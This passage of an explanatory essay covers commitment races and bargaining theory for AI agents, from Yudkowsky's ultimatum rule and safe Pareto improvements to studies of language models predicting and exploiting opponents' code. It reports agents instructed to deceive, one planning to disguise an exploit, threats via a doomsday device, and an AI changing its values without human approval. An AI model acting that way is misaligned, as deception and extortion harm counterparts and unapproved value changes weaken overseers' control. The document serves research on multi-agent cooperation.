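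Other commenters pointed out that the scheme is weak because each side's idea of fairness determines only what the other side gets. A could declare that B's fair share is 10 units and still receive 50, so it could threaten B without losing anything itself. In Yudkowsky's version, a side that exaggerates its claim ends up worse off.

How much the committer should lose by making an unfair demand depends on the other responders it might face. Yudkowsky notes in the same discussion that the penalty must be steep enough that a few pushovers don't make unfair demands profitable on average. Suppose one responder in five accepts anything, the rest follow the probabilistic rule, and proposers can't tell them apart. A demand for 9 then earns 5.76 on average. To bring this below the 5 from an even split, the rule-followers would have to accept only 44 per cent of such demands instead of 55. A responder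 whose rule proposers can't read in advance therefore has to refuse more often, and gets less on average from those who make the demand anyway.

None of this determines what is fair. Yudkowsky assumes that a definition of fairness exists, and acknowledges the problem that players' payoffs have no common scale. Doubling all of one player's payoffs doesn't change that player's preferences, but it changes which outcome looks equal. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), which formalizes his idea, lets the players decide what is fair by giving each a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited.

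### Choosing a policy before hearing the demand

A responder who hears a demand for 9 can get 1 by accepting, or an average of 0.55 by following the probabilistic rule, so he needs some reason to follow the rule. A binding device would supply one, as it does for any other commitment. Some decision theorists argue that he doesn't need a device, because a rational agent would follow the rule anyway.

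Under their proposal, called updatelessness, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned of the other side's commitment. Suppose that before hearing any demand, the responder thinks that half of all proposers read his rule and the other half are bound to demand 9. The probabilistic rule is then worth about 2.8 to him on average, and accepting everything is worth 1. When he hears a demand for 9, he learns that this proposer is one of those bound to make it, so accepting would be better. An ordinary agent would then accept, but an updateless one sticks to the rule because it was the better policy before he heard the demand.

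Being updateless can require an agent to do something that it knows will turn out badly. The philosopher William MacAskill has described an extreme case, simplified here. An agent must take one of two boxes, and can see that the left one contains a bomb. Taking the right one has a small cost. A predictor put the bomb there only if it expected the agent to take the right box, and it errs once in a trillion trillion cases. An updateless agent takes the left box and dies, because an agent with that policy would almost always have found the box empty and avoided the cost.

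Many philosophers regard such results as a refutation. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, gives the same advice in this case. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a paper on it, explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why he considers the theory mistaken. The dispute matters less for bargaining than it may seem, because even critics can agree that it would be good to have committed to the policy in advance. They deny only that following it is rational for someone who hasn't.

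Yudkowsky concludes that capable agents don't need to reward whoever commits first. In his view, commitment races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to somebody who seems committed. If a proposer demands 6 and threatens to leave both sides with nothing, he would give her 6 with a probability slightly below 5/6. Committing earlier wouldn't help her, because his answer doesn't depend on when she committed.

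Kokotajlo largely agrees about agents of that kind. His argument concerned agents who best-respond, and he thinks such an agent has good reason to stop best-responding once it understands the race. He is less sure that the AI systems people build will be so sensible. Standard accounts of rationality recommend best-responding, which works well for an agent acting alone, and a system might make harmful commitments before it learns the problem with this approach.

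Martín Soto objects that the policy updatelessness recommends depends on the agent's prior, meaning what it believed before it learned anything about the other side. In the ultimatum game, a responder who starts out believing that fewer than one proposer in ten will read his rule does best, judged by that belief, to accept every offer. He can therefore be perfectly updateless and still give in to every demand for 9.

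The proposer may be updateless too. If she starts out believing that nine responders in ten accept anything, she expects a demand of 9 to earn her about 8.6. If she then meets a responder who expected half of proposers to read his rule, they both get nothing 45 per cent of the time. Neither will reconsider after learning about the other, because updateless agents ignore such information. If they used it, they would be open to exploitation again. Soto thinks that no decision theory can remove this trade-off in every situation, though he allows that real agents may have similar enough beliefs to avoid most of the losses.

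Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that the proposer and the responder are in symmetric positions. The responder hopes the proposer will reason, "He refuses high demands, so I should make a modest one." The proposer hopes the responder will reason, "She never makes modest demands, so I should accept a high one." Fear of losing bargaining power can lead each to commit, and may also make each unwilling to adapt to the other. An agent who committed early to a high demand, when most others seemed likely to accept it, wasn't being stupid, even if the commitment later causes a fight. Refusing the demand prevents exploitation, in that the committed side doesn't profit, but both sides can still be hurt.

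In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but he objects to how confidently people usually argue for this. Neither he nor Soto disputes the arithmetic of Yudkowsky's rule. Their objections concern proposers who didn't read the rule or who committed before they could read it.

### Making the fights less costly

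Agents that can't be sure of reaching an agreement might still agree to make disagreement less destructive. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way to do this called a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to how agents bargain that leaves nobody worse off, whatever their original strategies were.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) defines safe Pareto improvements for programs. Let p be a pair of programs, and let f be a rule that replaces each program in the pair with a new one, giving the pair f(p). Then f is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every p, each player gets at least as much from f(p) as from p, and for some p at least one player gets strictly more. The players don't have to agree on what is fair, or even know which programs they would otherwise have used.

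The main method for making safe Pareto improvements is renegotiation. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) illustrates it with two agents negotiating over the values of a powerful successor. A will demand half, whatever happens. B will demand 80 per cent and set off a doomsday device if A refuses, so the device goes off. Now suppose each agent adds a clause to its program. If their demands clash and the other program has a similar clause, the program proposes that they fight for control without the device. The agents make the same demands and still clash, but the device isn't used.

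Another method is the surrogate goal. Suppose somebody threatens to burn down a merchant's warehouse unless the merchant pays. The merchant could send a negotiator who cares as much about a worthless wooden sign as the merchant does about the warehouse, and who gives in to threats against the sign exactly as often as the merchant would have given in to threats against the warehouse. If the sign is slightly easier to burn, the threatener will threaten that instead. The threatener gets paid as often as before, but if the negotiator refuses, the merchant loses only a sign.

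The agents could also agree to simulate a war and abide by the result. Single combat between champions is a rough historical precedent. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies improvements that rely on promises the other side can catch being broken afterwards. Such promises may be easier to arrange than proof in advance.

Agents may still disagree about which improvement to adopt, which would recreate the original problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues give conditions under which each agent would choose to take part and would do no worse than if it had conceded everything the other side demanded. For Kokotajlo's two AIs, this guarantees A at least 50 units and B at least 33, the amounts they get when each receives what the other considers fair.

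That guarantee shares a weakness with the commenter's scheme: a side may have little to lose by demanding more. In the race in Chicken, without any protection against a collision, each driver commits two times in three and has an expected payoff of 4/3. Suppose both cars now stop automatically if both drivers have committed, and each driver then gets 1, as much as by giving way. If the drivers still commit two times in three, their expected payoff rises to about 1.78. But committing is now at least as good as waiting whatever the other driver does, and better if the other waits. If both commit every time, each gets only 1. Weaker protection has a smaller effect in the same direction. If each gets 0.5 after a collision, they commit four times in five in the symmetric equilibrium and have an expected payoff of 1.2.

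The 2026 agenda considers two conditions meant to prevent this. Under participation independence, an agent's demands are the same as if the other side hadn't taken part in the improvement. Under foreknowledge independence, they are the same as if the agent had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. The drivers who always commit meet the first condition, since they choose without seeing each other's choice. They violate the second, because without the automatic brakes they would have committed less often. DiGiovanni leaves open whether the second condition is necessary. The example gives one reason to want it, but assumes that the drivers play an equilibrium. A later post, summarised on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, argues that equilibrium play is a misleading way to think about bargaining.

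Other difficulties concern what agents believe and can check. An agent might expect opponents who refuse to take part to bargain more aggressively against those who do, or worry that taking part signals something about its own aggressiveness. To rule out exploitation, the 2024 paper assumes that each agent can verify how the other's program would have responded to programs it never met. Agents can't do this if programs can conceal their response functions. DiGiovanni adds that one of the paper's algorithms needs to be reworked because it offers its fallback too freely, which leaves an opponent with little to lose by bargaining harder against it.

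The order of decisions may also matter. If an agent adopts a surrogate goal before it sets its demands, it sets them while it still cares about the threats it will face. If it adopts the goal afterwards, somebody with nothing at stake in the new threats may have chosen the demands, and the safe Pareto improvement could come too late.

For this reason, much of the agenda concerns keeping the option open. The center plans to test whether AI models recommend commitments that would rule out such improvements, to study when agents would want to adopt them, and to prepare for AI systems to do some of the research. Developers could rule out these improvements by accident. For example, a company might take the sensible precaution against misalignment of forbidding its AI system to change its values without human approval. The system then couldn't adopt a surrogate goal if a conflict had left no human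 able to approve it. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system has no way to check in with humans.

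## What has been observed in AI agents

An agent that wants to lead by reading another agent's program has to predict what that program will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can make such predictions. They showed the models the source code of 239 programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent who always cooperates. Random guessing would be right half the time.

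Many of the programs are well known, and a model might recognise one by its name. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner therefore repeated the test with the comments and class names removed, and again with nearly every name in the code replaced by meaningless text.

| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
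| **GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step** | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| **Mistral Small, reasoning step by step** | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| **Mistral Small, answering at once** | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Scrambling the names made little difference to the best models, which suggests they were following the logic of the code. They did worse on programs that randomise. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the figures probably understate what current models can do.

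However, the test covers only one point of each program's response function. Tit-for-tat and a program that always cooperates both count as "yes", because both cooperate with a cooperator. A leader needs to tell them apart because, with the usual payoffs, defecting for ten rounds earns 50 against the program that always cooperates but only 14 against tit-for-tat, compared with 30 for cooperating. A model could answer every question correctly without knowing which programs it could exploit.

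### Programs written to play each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the language model Kimi-K2 write programs for both sides of a game. Each contest had ten matches, and both sides submitted a new program for each match. A program could read its opponent's current code while playing. Before writing its next program, the model could read the opponent's previous program and the results so far.

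The programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid that holds one coin of each player's colour. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Players cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour.

Selfish agents were told to maximise their score. Cooperative agents were told to do so as cooperatively as possible, while defending themselves if necessary, and deceptive agents could deceive the opponent whenever it helped. All three kinds generally scored highest against the cooperative agents, which the selfish and deceptive agents exploited to a degree that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe as moderate. The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents.

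Another model, GPT-4o, judged the purpose of each program. It found attempts at exploitation most often among the deceptive agents, while the cooperative ones mostly defended themselves. These counts include failed attempts.

One deceptive agent in the Coin Game noticed that its opponent's program followed a fixed rule for chasing coins. It planned to exploit this much as a leader would, by predicting the opponent's reply to each possible move and choosing the move with the best result. It also planned to disguise the calculation as a simple rule. But the program it submitted, which the paper prints in full, predicts the same reply whichever move it is considering. The prediction therefore changes every move's score by the same amount and never affects the choice.

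The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, and were often variants of tit-for-tat that looked only at past moves. Most of the adaptation happened between matches, when the model read a program that its opponent was about to replace. Neither side could write its program in response to one it knew was final, so the contests are more like two sides learning about each other than a leader facing a follower.

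Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the payoffs to simulate populations in which successful types of agent became more common. In the Coin Game, the purely selfish type took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable.

They also tried a less fragile alternative to the program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. They asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperate with similar opponents, without letting the two sides coordinate. Over ten pairings, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 cases out of 306. Cooperation therefore doesn't require identical code, but these results may not be evidence that the programs detected similarity, because the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and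 using tit-for-tat as a fallback, which would produce the same pattern.

Lin and colleagues tested their method, in which a language model best-responds to fixed code, on coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. They report that it worked well, but players in such games have little reason to exploit each other. The prisoner's dilemma is also a poor test of leadership, because a player gains nothing by committing to a single action in it. Chicken or the ultimatum game would test more of the theory.

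### How much a program has to see

Two AI agents may each know only part of how the other works. Duclaux and colleagues model this in the prisoner's dilemma by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each of eight known programs. The probabilities depend on which program the opponent is, but may not identify it. The eight programs are fixed, and include DupocBot and one that always defects. None is a language model.

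Each program also has a level of caution, α. It cooperates if it assigns a probability of at least α to facing an opponent it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity. Suppose DupocBot assigns an 85 per cent probability to facing a program it can prove will cooperate, and 15 per cent to facing a defector. It cooperates if α is 0.8 and defects if α is 0.9. With α at 0.8, a defector that induces this belief can exploit DupocBot, which could never happen if DupocBot had access to the defector's code.

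Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity that the belief removes, from 0 to 1. They tried beliefs based on how similarly programs behave and beliefs based on how similar their code looks. For each level of transparency and caution, they found the equilibria and ran simulations of populations in which programs with higher payoffs spread.

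Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With beliefs based on behaviour and α at 0.8, every equilibrium led to mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With α at 0.5, the transparency threshold for cooperation was 0.14 for beliefs based on behaviour and 0.07 for beliefs based on code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

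Above the threshold, a player who switches to an exploitative program can change the opponent's belief enough that the opponent defects too, so switching no longer benefits the player. Below it, populations almost always ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of low transparency, where they cycled without settling.

The sharp threshold depends partly on an assumption about how long certain proofs must be. That problem is unsolved, and the outcomes of two pairings depend on the answer. When Duclaux and colleagues made the opposite assumption, populations still reached full cooperation at high transparency, but no single threshold separated cooperation from defection.

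### Taking the first offer

A language model that accepts whatever it is offered first may look like a follower giving in to a leader. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied this behaviour in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Some agents acted for customers who wanted a meal or a contractor, and others for competing businesses. A customer's agent could search for businesses, ask them questions, receive priced proposals, and pay for one. Its instructions were to find the cheapest business that met all the customer's requirements.

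Bansal and colleagues found that every model they tested was severely biased towards the first proposal it received, which gave response speed a 10 to 30 times advantage over quality.

When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total gains fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads some agents to contact less suitable businesses, whose poor offers may then arrive first.

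This bias differs from a best response to a commitment. Suppose a meal is worth $20 to a customer, one restaurant offers it for $12, and another would offer it for $9 a moment later. The customer gains $8 by taking the first offer and $11 by waiting. The first offer doesn't rule out the second, so accepting at once is a mistake unless the delay would hurt the customer or the first offer might lapse. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, a responder who accepts 1 unit out of 10 has no other offer to wait for.

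A business that knows about the bias can still exploit it. It only has to answer before its rivals, without binding itself to a price, and it then has less reason to make a good offer. This advantage comes from speed, whereas a retailer that rarely changes its prices can lead because it is slow. The customer's remedy is also simpler than in bargaining with a committed opponent, because the agent can collect several offers before choosing and doesn't need to refuse a beneficial one.

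An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying whether a poor first offer is final. An agent that best-responds would accept the offer if it was final and otherwise wait for a better one. A biased agent would accept it either way. An agent using Yudkowsky's rule for the ultimatum game would sometimes refuse an unfair offer even if it was final. The marketplace results don't show how a language model would respond to a commitment it can't escape.

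### Commitments that need everyone's consent

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, trained agents to use commitments that don't create a leader. These agents learned by trial and error in simulated games and weren't language models. Each step of a game has three stages:

1. Each agent proposes an action for itself.
2. All the agents see the proposals, and each decides whether to commit to the combined plan.
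3. If everyone commits, they must carry out the plan. If anyone refuses, all of them are free to act as they like.

The training method accounts for how an agent's proposal affects the others' willingness to commit. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, and to defect if there was no agreement. Agents that learned independently, without any way to commit, ended up defecting.

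Zhu and colleagues also tried a game in which, if only one player gives way, that player gets −1 and the other gets 2. Otherwise both get 0. In a single round, one player can gain only if the other loses, but if they take turns giving way, each gains 1 every two rounds. When the agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns.

In one version, the training also penalised proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be without an agreement. With this penalty, the method worked in groups of up to ten agents deciding whether to contribute to a common fund, and the agents accepted more than 99 per cent of the joint plans. Part of this success may come from the penalty, which steers the agents towards plans that benefit everyone.

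When an opponent always proposes defection in the prisoner's dilemma, Zhu and colleagues' agents reject the plan and defect. Zhu and colleagues describe this as robustness, but defecting is the agents' best response in any case, so the result doesn't show whether they would resist an opponent who had bound itself to an unfair demand that they would do better to accept. The agents also learned to accept plans in which they defect while the other cooperates, so the other agent's right to refuse is what prevents such plans.

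That right would also limit a driver in Chicken. Suppose the drivers play the randomised equilibrium if they fail to agree, which gives each an expected payoff of 2. A driver would then refuse a plan where he alone swerves and gets 1, but accept one where both swerve and each gets 3. The protection fails if the other driver can commit to going straight before the negotiation begins.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation led by Lewis Hammond, argues that credible commitments can help AI agents cooperate but can also enable extortion. A system that lets an agent bind itself without anyone else's consent could be used for either purpose. The system Zhu and colleagues tested makes extortion harder, because an agent can refuse any plan that would leave it worse off than it would be with no agreement.
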